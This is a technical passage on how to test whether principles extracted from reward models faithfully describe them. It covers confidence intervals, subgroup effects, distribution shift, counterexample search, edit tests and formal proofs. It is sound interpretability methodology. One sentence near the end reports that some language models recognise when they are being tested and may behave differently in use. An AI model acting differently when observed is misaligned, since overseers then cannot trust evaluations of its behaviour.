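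Small test sets can make a difference look meaningful when it isn't. Krishnan and colleagues had a judge model count how many extracted principles each reply satisfied and predict that the reply with the higher count would win. On Truthy-DPO, a dataset about factual humility, the judge was right on 72.7% of held-out pairs with the principles and 77.3% without them. The test had 44 pairs, so the judge got 32 right with the principles and 34 without. The interval for the 72.7% figure runs from about 58% to 84%.

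The other results from that experiment, on 300 pairs each, show why a held-out score should be compared with the judge's accuracy without the principles. On a dataset of code with inserted bugs, the judge reached 98.7% accuracy with the principles and 98.0% without them. On code security, the principles raised its accuracy from 45.0% to 66.7%. The code security result is much better evidence that the principles had captured something, even though the score is lower.

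When two rule sets are tested on the same pairs, the difference between them depends only on the pairs where exactly one matches the reward model, so their separate confidence intervals are a poor guide to which is better. Suppose one matches the model on 900 of 1,000 pairs and the other on 885. If the first alone matches on 40 pairs and the second alone on 25, the standard error of the 15-pair difference is about $\sqrt{40+25}$, or 8 pairs, and the 95% interval just includes zero. If the counts are 20 and 5, the standard error is 5 pairs and the first rule set is clearly better.

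All of this assumes independent pairs, and pairs from one person usually resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two cases from the same person. The 15,754 PRISM pairs come to about 15 per person. If $\rho$ were 0.1, the divisor would be 2.4, and the pairs would carry about as much information as 6,500 independent ones.

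A perfect score also has an interval. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the data don't rule out:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If extracted rules match a reward model on all $n$ test pairs, the 95% upper confidence limit on their disagreement rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Rules that match the model on all of 1,000 pairs may therefore still disagree with it on 0.3% of pairs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pairs with no disagreements. If one disagreement turns up, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and the same assurance takes about 47,000 pairs. For a reward model that scores a million pairs a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 daily disagreements.

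### What an average can hide

The 100 disagreements in the 1,000-pair example may not be spread evenly. Suppose 50 of the pairs are safety-relevant, for instance because one reply explains how to get a weapon, and 30 of the disagreements are among those 50.

| | Pairs | Matches | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Other | 950 | 880 | 92.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

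On the safety-relevant pairs, the rules agree with the model 40% of the time, which is no better than chance. The interval is wide, from about 28% to 54%, but it rules out agreement near 90%. Overall agreement is barely affected because these pairs make up only 5% of the data.

Burger gives the general formula. If the test distribution $\mu$ divides into groups $A_1, \dots, A_K$, the overall disagreement is

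$$D = \sum_{k} \mu(A_k)\, D_k,$$

where $D_k$ is the disagreement within group $k$ and $\mu(A_k)$ is that group's share of the cases. The near-undecided cases in Burger's experiment had twice the average squared disagreement but contributed less than a tenth of the total. Burger therefore recommends deciding which inputs an explanation is meant to describe before scoring it.

To estimate a fidelity near 90% to within three points, a researcher needs almost 400 safety-relevant pairs. If such pairs make up 5% of the data, finding that many by random sampling means drawing nearly 8,000 pairs. A researcher needs fewer pairs if they deliberately collect safety-relevant ones and weight them back to their natural share when computing overall fidelity.

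Looking at many groups brings back the selection problem. With 20 groups and independent 95% intervals, there's a 64% chance that at least one interval misses its group's true value. A researcher can name the important groups before seeing the results, or check a surprising group on new pairs.

Some groups may be missing from the data. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which derives principles from people's stated reasons, points out that ordinary conversations rarely raise safety and harm, so principles extracted from them will underemphasise both. When PRISM participants described what they wanted from chatbots in general, they brought up safety, fairness and tone much more often. Holding out some of the ordinary conversations wouldn't reveal the gap, because those cases would be missing from the held-out part too.

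### Shifted data

Fidelity can fall when the mix of cases changes, even if the rules and the reward model don't. Suppose fidelity is 40% on safety-relevant pairs and 92.6% on the rest. If safety-relevant pairs grew from 5% to 30% of the cases, overall fidelity would drop from 90% to 77%. Anyone who has measured fidelity separately for each group can predict this drop by reweighting the results to match the new mix. Reweighting doesn't help when the new cases are unlike any in the test, as when fidelity fell on Eshbaugh's low-income homes, which the training data had excluded.

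Preference datasets differ enough to change a rule's overall fidelity. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits annotators reward, compares human feedback from MultiPref, PRISM and general data from chatbot "arenas" (sites where visitors vote between two anonymous replies). It scores each trait for relevance, which is roughly how often the trait separates the two replies. Structured formatting has a relevance of 0.71 in the arena data and 0.20 in PRISM. Suppose a single rule about formatting matches a reward model on 80% of the pairs where it applies, and the remaining pairs are guessed at random. Its overall fidelity would be about 71% on pairs like the arena's and 56% on pairs like PRISM's, even though it is equally accurate on both where it applies.

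The direction of people's preferences also varies. In *Feedback Forensics*, annotators favour polite replies in MultiPref and PRISM but apparently not in the arena data. Applying a fixed set of rules to a different population can therefore lower the rules' accuracy without changing their fidelity to the model, provided the prompts and replies stay similar.

Changing the chatbot that writes the replies causes a different problem. According to *Beyond Preferences*, principles that a model already follows will seldom surface in conversations with it. If a chatbot never insults its users, no preference pair sets an insulting reply against a civil one, and extraction has no reason to produce a rule against insults. A reward model may still penalise insults because of what it learned elsewhere. The rules and the reward model would then agree until somebody used them on a ruder chatbot. (Training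 a chatbot against the rules also changes its replies.)

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) give a simple example in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. Two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are perfectly correlated. The model predicts yes when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation predicts yes when $x_1 \ge 0$. Fidelity is 100%, even though the explanation uses the wrong feature. If the two features become independent, and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50%. A rule about practical steps could fail in the same way if the model is actually responding to length. Held-out pairs won't reveal the error, however many there are, as long as the long replies are the ones with steps.

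They then measured the effect on three real datasets, each with records from two places. The datasets covered 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. For each dataset, they built explanations of a five-layer neural network using one place's records, and measured fidelity on those records and on the other place's. They compared their own method, ROPE, with three established ones: MUSE, which produces rule sets, and LIME and SHAP, which fit linear models near individual cases. They combined these linear models into an explanation of the whole network.

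| Method | Bail: same state | Bail: other state | Health: same county | Health: other county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 75% | 59% | 79% | 61% |
| LIME | 79% | 64% | 81% | 69% |
| SHAP | 76% | 66% | 83% | 68% |
| ROPE, one linear model | 61% | 59% | 70% | 68% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% | 77% | 84% | 78% |

Across all three datasets, MUSE lost 21% to 23% of its fidelity, LIME and SHAP lost 12% to 19%, and the versions of ROPE lost 0% to 7%. These losses are relative, so MUSE's 21% loss on the bail data is a fall of 16 percentage points. The starting fidelity was measured on the records used to build the explanations, so part of each loss may be the ordinary gap in fidelity between those records and new ones. A held-out sample from the original location would have separated this gap from the effect of the shift.

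Fidelity on the shifted data is a more useful measure than the loss in fidelity, because a poor explanation can also have a small loss. With one linear model, ROPE lost almost no fidelity on the bail data, but its fidelity started so low that LIME's was still higher in the second state.

### Extracting rules for the worst case

ROPE gets its robustness by changing what the extraction optimises. Ordinary extraction picks the explanation that disagrees least with the model on the available data. ROPE considers a whole set of shifted versions of the data and picks the explanation whose worst result is best:

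$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E}\; \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\delta}\big[\ell(E(x), B(x))\big].$$

Here $B$ is the model, $E$ is a candidate explanation and $\ell$ is the penalty for a disagreement. The distribution of the original data after every case is shifted by $\delta$ is $p_\delta$, and $\Delta$ is the set of shifts that change a few features by a limited amount.

For example, suppose two rule sets are scored on the original data and two altered versions of it. The first rule set has fidelities of 92%, 90% and 70%, and the second has 86%, 85% and 83%. Ordinary extraction would select the first rule set because it has the higher fidelity on the original data. Worst-case extraction selects the second because its lowest fidelity is 83%, compared with 70% for the first.

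Searching for the single worst shift takes a lot of computation, so Lakkaraju and colleagues let each case have its own worst shift and average the resulting penalties. That average is never lower than the original target, so lowering it also limits the worst case. For rule sets, they randomly sample several shifts and count a rule as wrong on a case if the model's answer differs from the rule's under any of them. They also cap the number of rules and favor sets that cover more cases.

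Unlike ordinary fidelity, the method guarantees that if the averaged worst-case error is at most $\epsilon$, changing any one feature by an allowed amount changes the explanation's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average. An explanation that relies on $x_1$ when the model relies on $x_2$ can't meet this condition with a small $\epsilon$.

They also tested whether the method finds the right rules. They used a readable rule set as the "black box" and extracted rules using data from the other place. On the bail records, the version of ROPE with several rule sets recovered 6.3 of the original rules on average, and MUSE recovered 4.4.

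Preference data have no obvious equivalent of $\delta$, because a numerical shift can't be added directly to text. A researcher could instead use several real datasets or topics as the set of shifts, and choose the rules with the highest minimum fidelity across them. The final test would then need a topic that wasn't used to choose the rules. Even then, the method would protect only against shifts similar to those in the set.

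### Extracted principles on other datasets

Recent work on written principles includes some tests of this kind, mostly of accuracy. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025), the revised version of *Auto-Rubric*, Xie, Huang and colleagues extracted criteria from two preference datasets and tested them on four other benchmarks covering chat, reasoning, coding and safety. On one, RewardBench2, a small language model judging with the criteria was 80.9% accurate, about 6.5 points better than without them. This gain is good evidence that the criteria transfer, but the model was already about 74% accurate without them.

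Krishnan and colleagues found much weaker transfer on a dataset of general chatbot requests. A judge preferred replies written under the extracted instructions to the unmodified model's replies only 55% of the time, against 70% for replies from the copy trained on 1,000 pairs. They conclude that one short set of rules can't capture preferences over such varied requests. The rules were also extracted from only 20 pairs, which probably didn't cover most of the test topics.

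*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) measured the fidelity of rules extracted from Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models that label text as harmful or harmless. Fidelity ranged from 57% to 98% across seven datasets. The highest figures came from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful requests, so a rule that labeled everything harmful might have done as well.

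They then altered 100 texts from each of five datasets and measured how much the accuracy of the judges and the rules changed. One alteration pasted unrelated text before and after the original. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, this lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 points and raised the accuracy of the rules extracted from it by 4.

Gajcin and colleagues count this as robustness, which it is for anyone who wants to replace the judge, but the rules became a less faithful description of the judge. On the unaltered data, the judge was one point more accurate than the rules, and fidelity was 83%. If the gap was the same on the 100 texts before they were altered, the rules were about 32 points more accurate than the judge afterwards. The difference in accuracy can't exceed the share of texts on which the rules and the judge disagree, so fidelity on the altered texts was at most about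 68%. The same calculation for HarmBench gives a fall in fidelity from 98% to at most 84%. Someone who checked only the original texts would not have learned that irrelevant padding changes the judge's decisions but not the rules'.

A simplified version of a model can match the original on familiar data but differ from it on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to close nested brackets and then simplified their internal representations. With only four dimensions left in one layer's representations, a simplified model still made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made mistakes. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets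 nested more deeply than in training. Someone judging the original by its simplified versions would have underrated it in the first case and overrated it in the second. Simplified versions of larger models trained on Java code were also less faithful on other programming languages than on Java.

These were simplified networks rather than written rules, but the cause is probably the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this the proxy fidelity problem, in which a stand-in may contain mechanisms that the original lacks. On new data, those mechanisms can give different answers. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models change during training, recommends testing explanations under controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it. For the deposit question, that would mean testing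 on short replies with practical steps and long replies without any.

Held-out scores from the original source can't show how well extracted rules will work on different data. Clifford and colleagues used different language models to extract two constitutions from PRISM, and the two scored 65.7% and 66.0% on the test pairs. One is largely about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while the other includes cleaning steps, cash-flow advice and inviting the user to elaborate. Their verdicts could easily differ on a new topic, and the scores wouldn't help someone choose between them. A change from testing to ordinary use can also be a shift. Some recent language models recognise when they are being tested, so rules extracted from their behaviour in tests may not describe their behaviour in use.

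## Tests built to find disagreement

Random test cases can miss a wrong rule if the cases that would expose it are rare. Suppose a rule set disagrees with a reward model only when one reply is polite but useless, which happens in 1 pair of replies in 100. A small sample may contain no such pair. A large sample would give a fidelity of 99%, and most readers would probably dismiss the missing 1% as noise. It's usually more efficient to search for cases where the rules and the model disagree.

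### Cases that isolate one condition

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies by meeting all six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men).
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
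4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, each with 12 relevant inputs and 52 irrelevant ones. Half met all the conditions. For each condition, the other half included 200 cases designed to fail it, with the remaining values chosen at random. Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, which were 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% accurate on 2,000 new cases from the same program.

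The labels come from the six conditions, so these figures also measure how faithfully the conditions describe each network. Someone who used the written law to summarize what the networks do could have reported about 99% agreement on new data.

Bench-Capon then built cases that met every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied the age from 0 to 100 for men and women. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved nearly everyone, including children. The network with three hidden layers, which had the lowest accuracy, responded to age, but it approved people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were 15 years apart instead of 5. Distance and patient status had no effect on any network's decisions. The law was therefore a bad description of how the networks handled two of its six conditions.

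The ordinary test hid this because most unqualified claimants fail several conditions at once. Suppose a network checks $k$ of the conditions and assumes that the rest are met, and that random values fail any given condition half the time. The network wrongly approves a claimant only if the case was designed to fail an unchecked condition and happens to meet all the checked ones. Out of 2,400 cases, the expected number of errors is

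$$200\,(6-k)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}.$$

With four conditions, the formula gives 25 errors, or an accuracy of 98.95%. With three, it gives 96.9%. The assumed failure rate of one half is too low for some conditions. For example, a random record of five contributions fails the second condition 26 times in 32, so the real test was probably easier to pass than the formula suggests.

On test cases where every unqualified claimant failed exactly one condition, accuracy dropped to between 72% and 77%. If half of the claimants qualified, as in training, a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would have scored 83%, so the networks had probably also learned some of the other four conditions badly.

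Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and added scores for the cases that isolate one condition. They compare these cases to unit tests, which check one component of a program at a time. In the table, unqualified claimants fail one or more conditions in "mixed" training data and exactly one in "single" training data. Ranges cover the three networks, and the last row gives one network's scores.

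| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Only age and sex vary | Only distance and patient status vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 50,000 single | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The networks in the first row did worse on age and sex than a rule that refused everyone, which would have scored 57.5%. Giving them about 20 times as many cases of the same kind raised the scores in the last two columns by 8 to 16 points. Using only 2,400 single-failure cases instead raised those scores by roughly 30 points, though accuracy on the ordinary test fell slightly.

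In the 1993 experiment, the network with one hidden layer scored 72.25% on the single-failure test after mixed training and 97.91% after single-failure training. The ordinary test could not have revealed this improvement, because the network scored 99.25% on it after either kind of training.

A test that isolates one condition can still mislead if most of its cases have the same answer. Steging and colleagues also trained networks on the Dutch law that decides when someone must pay for damage they caused, using ten yes-or-no facts. Networks trained on 500 cases were 98% to 99% accurate on an ordinary test, and 91% to 94% accurate on 128 cases that isolated whether the act could be imputed to the person. However, the act could be imputed in 112 of those 128 cases. In the other 16, where the correct output was 0, the networks with three hidden layers gave an average output of 0.875.

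Bench-Capon could find the ignored conditions only because the law was known in advance. This is less of a problem with an extracted rule set, because each rule names a condition to test. A researcher can build pairs of replies that differ only in that condition and check whether the reward model scores them differently. These pairs can expose a rule that the model doesn't follow, but they won't reveal a consideration that the model uses and the rules omit.

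Ordinary preference pairs are probably a poor substitute for tests built to find disagreement, because the better reply tends to be better in several ways at once, much as an unqualified claimant in the mixed data fails several conditions. Bench-Capon thought real benefit claims might be more informative than the mixed data, since people with no chance of qualifying seldom apply, but didn't consider this argument conclusive.

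### Searching for counterexamples

Unlike isolating a condition, searching for counterexamples doesn't require some idea of which condition to test. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied such a search to recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. These networks process a string one symbol at a time and, in this case, accept or reject it.

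The extracted rules take the form of a finite automaton, which is a set of states with arrows between them. Each symbol in a string moves the automaton along an arrow to its next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. To build one, Weiss and colleagues used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It relies on a "teacher" that can answer two types of query. A membership query gives the teacher a string and gets back "accept" or "reject". An equivalence query gives the teacher a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it's right or returns a string on which it's wrong. The extraction works as follows:

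1. L\* makes membership queries about short strings and records the answers in a table. The network answers each query by classifying the string.
2. Once the table determines where every arrow should lead, L\* builds the smallest automaton that fits it and submits an equivalence query.
3. If the teacher returns a counterexample, L\* uses it to extend the table, adds at least one state and makes more membership queries.
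4. If the teacher finds no counterexample, L\* returns the automaton.

Equivalence queries are the difficult part, because nobody can run the network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore grouped the network's internal states into regions and treated each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They followed both automata in parallel until the two conflicted, then ran the network on the strings involved. If the network's output differed from that of the L\* automaton, they had a counterexample. Otherwise the rough automaton was wrong, so they split one of its regions and started again.

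Every counterexample found this way is real, because the network itself classified the string. Finding none doesn't prove equivalence, since the two automata can agree and both be wrong. In one experiment, the search ended with a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

In a harder test, Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise balanced parentheses, with letters allowed anywhere in the string. One network classified all 44,697 of its training strings correctly, including strings with parentheses nested 11 deep. L\* produced a series of automata, each correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample added one more level. After the automata reached depth 8, the search found a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted.

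They also tried answering equivalence queries with random strings. With the same 400-second limit, this method got no further than depth 2 and never found the network's mistake. The resulting automaton agreed with the network on 87% of the training strings, compared with 99.98% for the automaton from the directed search. Random strings rarely contain nested parentheses. For example, "((()))" is one of about 480 million possible six-symbol strings.

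Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and was 100% accurate on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The test strings were valid addresses and altered versions of them, so a perfect score was weak evidence about other kinds of string. After nearly three minutes, L\* had built an automaton with 134 states that still did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes this network.

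Counterexamples show that the rules and the model disagree, but not how often. Ten counterexamples might be strings that nobody will ever type, or they might all belong to a common kind of input. A researcher can find out by identifying what the counterexamples have in common and measuring how often such inputs occur in use.

The same approach could work for a reward model, with some changes. Membership queries are easy, because the model can score any two replies. For equivalence queries, a researcher could have a language model write pairs of replies meant to make the rules and the reward model disagree, then run both on each pair. Finding no disagreement would be weak evidence that the rules are right unless the method is known to find errors that exist. The researcher could test this by deleting or reversing a rule on purpose and checking whether the search finds the error.

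### Editing what a rule names

Suppose a rule is to prefer step-by-step explanations. If the reward model follows this rule, adding steps to a reply should raise its score and removing them should lower it. He and colleagues used this test to train and evaluate the explainer described earlier, which names behaviours that a reward model seems to favour.

For each pair, the explainer names a behaviour $m$ that is clearer in the higher-scoring reply $y^H$ than in the lower-scoring reply $y^L$. A language model finds the phrases that show the behaviour and edits as little as possible around them, leaving other mistakes in place. With $r$ for the reward model's score, the explanation passes both tests if

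$$r(y^L_{+m}) - r(y^L) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad r(y^H_{-m}) - r(y^H) < 0.$$

In one example, a user asked for the solution to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is −1. One reply gave numbered steps and arrived at 24, and the other gave only the answer 4. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored the reply with steps at 4.8 and the short one at 2.4. Removing the step-by-step explanation lowered the first score by 3.6, and adding one to the short reply raised its score by 1.3. The model was therefore rewarding the steps even though both answers were wrong.

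Explanations that predict a reward model's choices often fail this test. The explainer that reached 91.6% accuracy did so in predicting the choices of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, but only 65.3% of its explanations passed when the behaviour was added, 58.6% when it was removed, and 48.4% in both directions. At least 43% of the explanations therefore predicted the preferred reply correctly but failed at least one edit. The behaviours they describe may accompany high scores without affecting them.

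If edits raised or lowered scores at random, about 25% of explanations would pass both tests. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained on the reward model's responses, 35.6% passed. A better baseline would be the pass rate for unrelated edits of the same size, because rewriting a reply can change its score regardless of the edit's purpose.

Some of the edits also change more than the behaviour they're supposed to test. One confused reply to a question about why cattle can fly credited them with "wings or the ability to fly". Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. He and colleagues treat this as a test of answering directly, but the edit also made the reply more accurate. Two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should, though one of the two had written the edits. Earlier work that He and colleagues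 cite uses a second rewrite to correct for changes caused by the rewriting itself.

A failed test can be ambiguous too. If a reply has both numbered steps and headings, removing the numbers may not change the score much, even if the reward model gives higher scores to structured replies, because the headings still make the structure clear.

The pass rates also don't measure how much the score changes. When a user asked whether a MacBook has three or four legs, adding a clarification to the lower-scoring reply raised its score by 5.6 points, while removing the clarification from the higher-scoring reply lowered its score by only 0.3. Both edits count as successes, but a rule set that gives clarification a fixed weight would predict changes of similar size.

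The results can guide retraining, as they did for the welfare networks. He and colleagues wrote new training pairs in which the worse reply had a superficial feature that the reward model favoured. Training FsfairX on a mixture of these and ordinary pairs raised its accuracy on a test of such weaknesses from 70.2% to 77.8%. Training it on the same number of ordinary pairs alone raised its accuracy to 74.8%.

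### Agreement in outputs and agreement in reasons

In the welfare experiment, the written law matched the networks' decisions on about 99% of ordinary cases, so its external fidelity was high. But its internal fidelity was poor, because the networks barely used two of the law's conditions to reach those decisions.

Internal fidelity is harder to measure. Bonasera and Carrizosa propose two measures for rules extracted from a random forest. The first is the share of trees with at least one complete root-to-leaf path among the extracted rules. The second is the share with at least one condition that appears in those rules. The second measure is very lenient. If 500 trees all tested whether income exceeded the same threshold, a single rule containing that test would count as representing all of them. Neither measure works for written principles about a reward model, since the principles aren't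 pieces of the model.

Comparing which inputs matter most to the rules and to the model applies more widely, but it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, from the decision to the inputs, and ranked the inputs by how strongly they were associated with the decision. Two irrelevant inputs ranked in the top twelve, but distance and patient status did not. A successful claim can have any distance or any patient status, as long as the two fit together.

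Examining a model's internals doesn't solve the problem by itself. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two reward models whose final score is a weighted sum of numbers in their last layer, so the score can be split exactly into contributions from each component of the network. Nadaf then swapped a component's activity between the preferred and the rejected reply and measured how much the score changed.

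Components with large contributions did not tend to have large effects when swapped. The average rank correlation between contribution and swap effect was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, over about 695 preference pairs each. Nadaf suggests that other pathways may compensate when one component changes. A rule that seems to match a component with a large contribution could therefore still be wrong about what drives the score.

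Edits to replies and swaps inside the network both test the reasons for a score by changing something and observing the result, but they provide different information. An edit can show that the score depends on practical steps without showing how the network detects them. For someone deciding whether a list of values describes a reward model, knowing what the score depends on is probably more important.

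### Proving that a rule holds

Tests can only find violations. To be certain that there are none, one needs a proof that covers every possible input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, defines a rule as a statement of the form

$$\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x)),$$

where $\varphi$ is a condition on the input $x$ and $\psi$ is a condition on the network's output $N(x)$. For example, $\varphi$ might be "age is below 60" and $\psi$ "the output is below 0.5". The rule holds if no input meets the first condition while its output breaks the second. The definition includes inputs that would never occur, such as an age of −40, unless $\varphi$ excludes them.

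Wurm studies networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For any given pattern of which units pass numbers on and which give zero, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Checking a rule for one pattern is easy, but a network with 50 units can have up to $2^{50}$ patterns, about a thousand trillion.

Wurm proves that deciding whether a set of rules holds for such a network is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can check the rules in polynomial time for every network. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution, so checking the rule "the output is always below 1" amounts to solving the puzzle. This result concerns the worst case, so some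 networks may still be easy to check.

Even if every rule is true of a model, the rules together may not determine its output. Wurm calls a rule set consistent if some network could satisfy every rule in it, and exhaustive if the rules leave at most one possible output for each input. The rule "if $x \le 0$, the output is 0" is consistent but not exhaustive, because it allows any output for positive $x$. Adding "if $x \ge 0$, the output is 0" makes the set exhaustive, since a network that satisfies both rules must always output 0. Exhaustiveness is stricter than coverage, because a rule that the output always lies between 0 and 10 covers every input but doesn't fix the output for any of them.

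Checking consistency or exhaustiveness is co-NP-hard for the usual types of rule. Wurm also shows that a finite set of such rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network gives the same output for every input.

If a network's output varies, there is a small region where the output changes steadily and each rule's condition applies either everywhere or nowhere. A second network can match the first outside this region but slightly rearrange the outputs inside it. Within the region, the second network gives only outputs that the first also gives there, so it obeys all the same rules, and the rules can't be used to distinguish the two networks.

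This limit matters for reward models if the rules are meant to reproduce exact scores. A finite list of if-then rules can confine a score to a range, and more rules can narrow that range, but they can't determine the exact value of a score that varies continuously. A formula that calculates the score from the input avoids the limit, which applies to rules like Wurm's, whose conclusions can refer only to the output. The limit also doesn't apply to rules that only need to reproduce which option the model picks. The full rule lists from *NN2Rules* do this exactly for their networks.

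Written principles can't yet be checked by proof, because a proof requires an exact definition of which inputs meet a rule's condition. "Age is below 60" is exact, but two readers, or two language models, may disagree about whether "contact a housing charity" meets the condition "the reply gives practical steps".

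## Rules written in natural language depend on who applies them

When the rules are ordinary sentences, a language model usually interprets them for each pair of replies. That model already has its own preferences among replies, so it may score well without relying much on the rules.

### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

Later work on extracted principles mostly starts from the method of Findeis and colleagues. It turns a set of preference pairs into a short list of principles, usually five, in these steps:

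1. Propose. A language model reads one pair with its label and suggests rules of up to ten words that might explain the choice. One prompt asks for any likely explanation, and another asks for bad traits that the annotator may have rewarded, such as drifting off topic.
2. Cluster. The model proposes many near-duplicates, so an embedding model converts each rule into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups rules whose numbers are close.
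3. Deduplicate. The method keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test. A language model reads each pair alongside a batch of rules. For every rule it picks the first reply, the second reply or "not applicable".
5. Filter. The method drops rules that apply to few pairs (under 10% by default), ranks the rest by right picks minus wrong picks, and keeps the top few.

Testing and filtering the rules contribute most to agreement. When Findeis and colleagues replaced those two steps with a random choice of rules, agreement fell from 86.7% to 51.7% on one artificial dataset.

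A language model judge was given a finished list of rules, and the list's score was how often the judge's choices matched the labels. The judge was also run without any rules.

| Data | Judge | No rules | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, neutral tastes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Artificial, common preferences | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92.2% |
| Artificial, common preferences reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84.4% |
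| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, first user | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, second user | GPT-4o | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM, first group | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, second group | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 61.5% |

The neutral tastes were preferences such as cats over dogs. Only the AlpacaEval rows use held-out pairs, and there are 65 of these. In the other rows, the rules were scored on the same pairs they came from, and some of those sets are very small. The first Chatbot Arena user had labelled 12 pairs and the second 9, so the average gain from the rules over six runs was about one pair for the first user and half a pair for the second.

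The AlpacaEval labels are majority votes of four human annotators, so 68.5% is an accuracy. A researcher could instead measure fidelity by having a reward model label the pairs and then running the same five steps.

### Discoverer, annotator and executor

Clifford and colleagues separate three jobs that a single language model often does. The *discoverer* proposes principles. The *annotator* applies each principle to each pair of replies and records either a vote for one reply or "not applicable". The *executor* makes the final choice.

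The discoverer has to guess the annotator's reasons. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example from a dataset whose annotators also explained their choices. A user typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both replies asked what this meant. The annotator objected to the tone of one reply, which seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. But the preferred reply was also longer and named the two words it couldn't interpret, so a discoverer might well propose "prefer the more detailed reply" instead.

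A principle's coverage is the share of pairs on which the annotator votes for one of the replies, and its accuracy is the share of those votes that match the labels. If an annotator applying "prefer practical steps" votes on 40 of 100 pairs, and 26 of those votes match the labels, the principle's coverage is 40% and its accuracy is 65%. Another annotator applying the same principle could produce a different coverage and accuracy.

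Executors matter because principles conflict. Take the question about the landlord who kept a deposit. Reply A explains how to get the money back, and reply B sympathises and predicts that the user will win. Suppose the list has four principles:

| Principle | Accuracy in training | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer practical steps | 70% | A |
| Prefer replies that acknowledge feelings | 62% | B |
| Prefer confident replies | 58% | B |
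| Prefer working code | 66% | Not applicable |

A majority vote picks B by two to one. A priority vote, in which the most accurate applicable principle decides, picks A. A language model given the four sentences could pick either, depending on how it weighs practical help against sympathy.

### Five executors for the same principles

Clifford and colleagues measured how often this happens on three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) with six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1). For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, the same model discovered the principles, annotated the pairs and served as the language-model executor. The other executors were the majority vote, the priority vote, a decision tree and LightGBM, which combines many small trees. They used only the annotator's votes on the selected principles.

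| Executor | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% |

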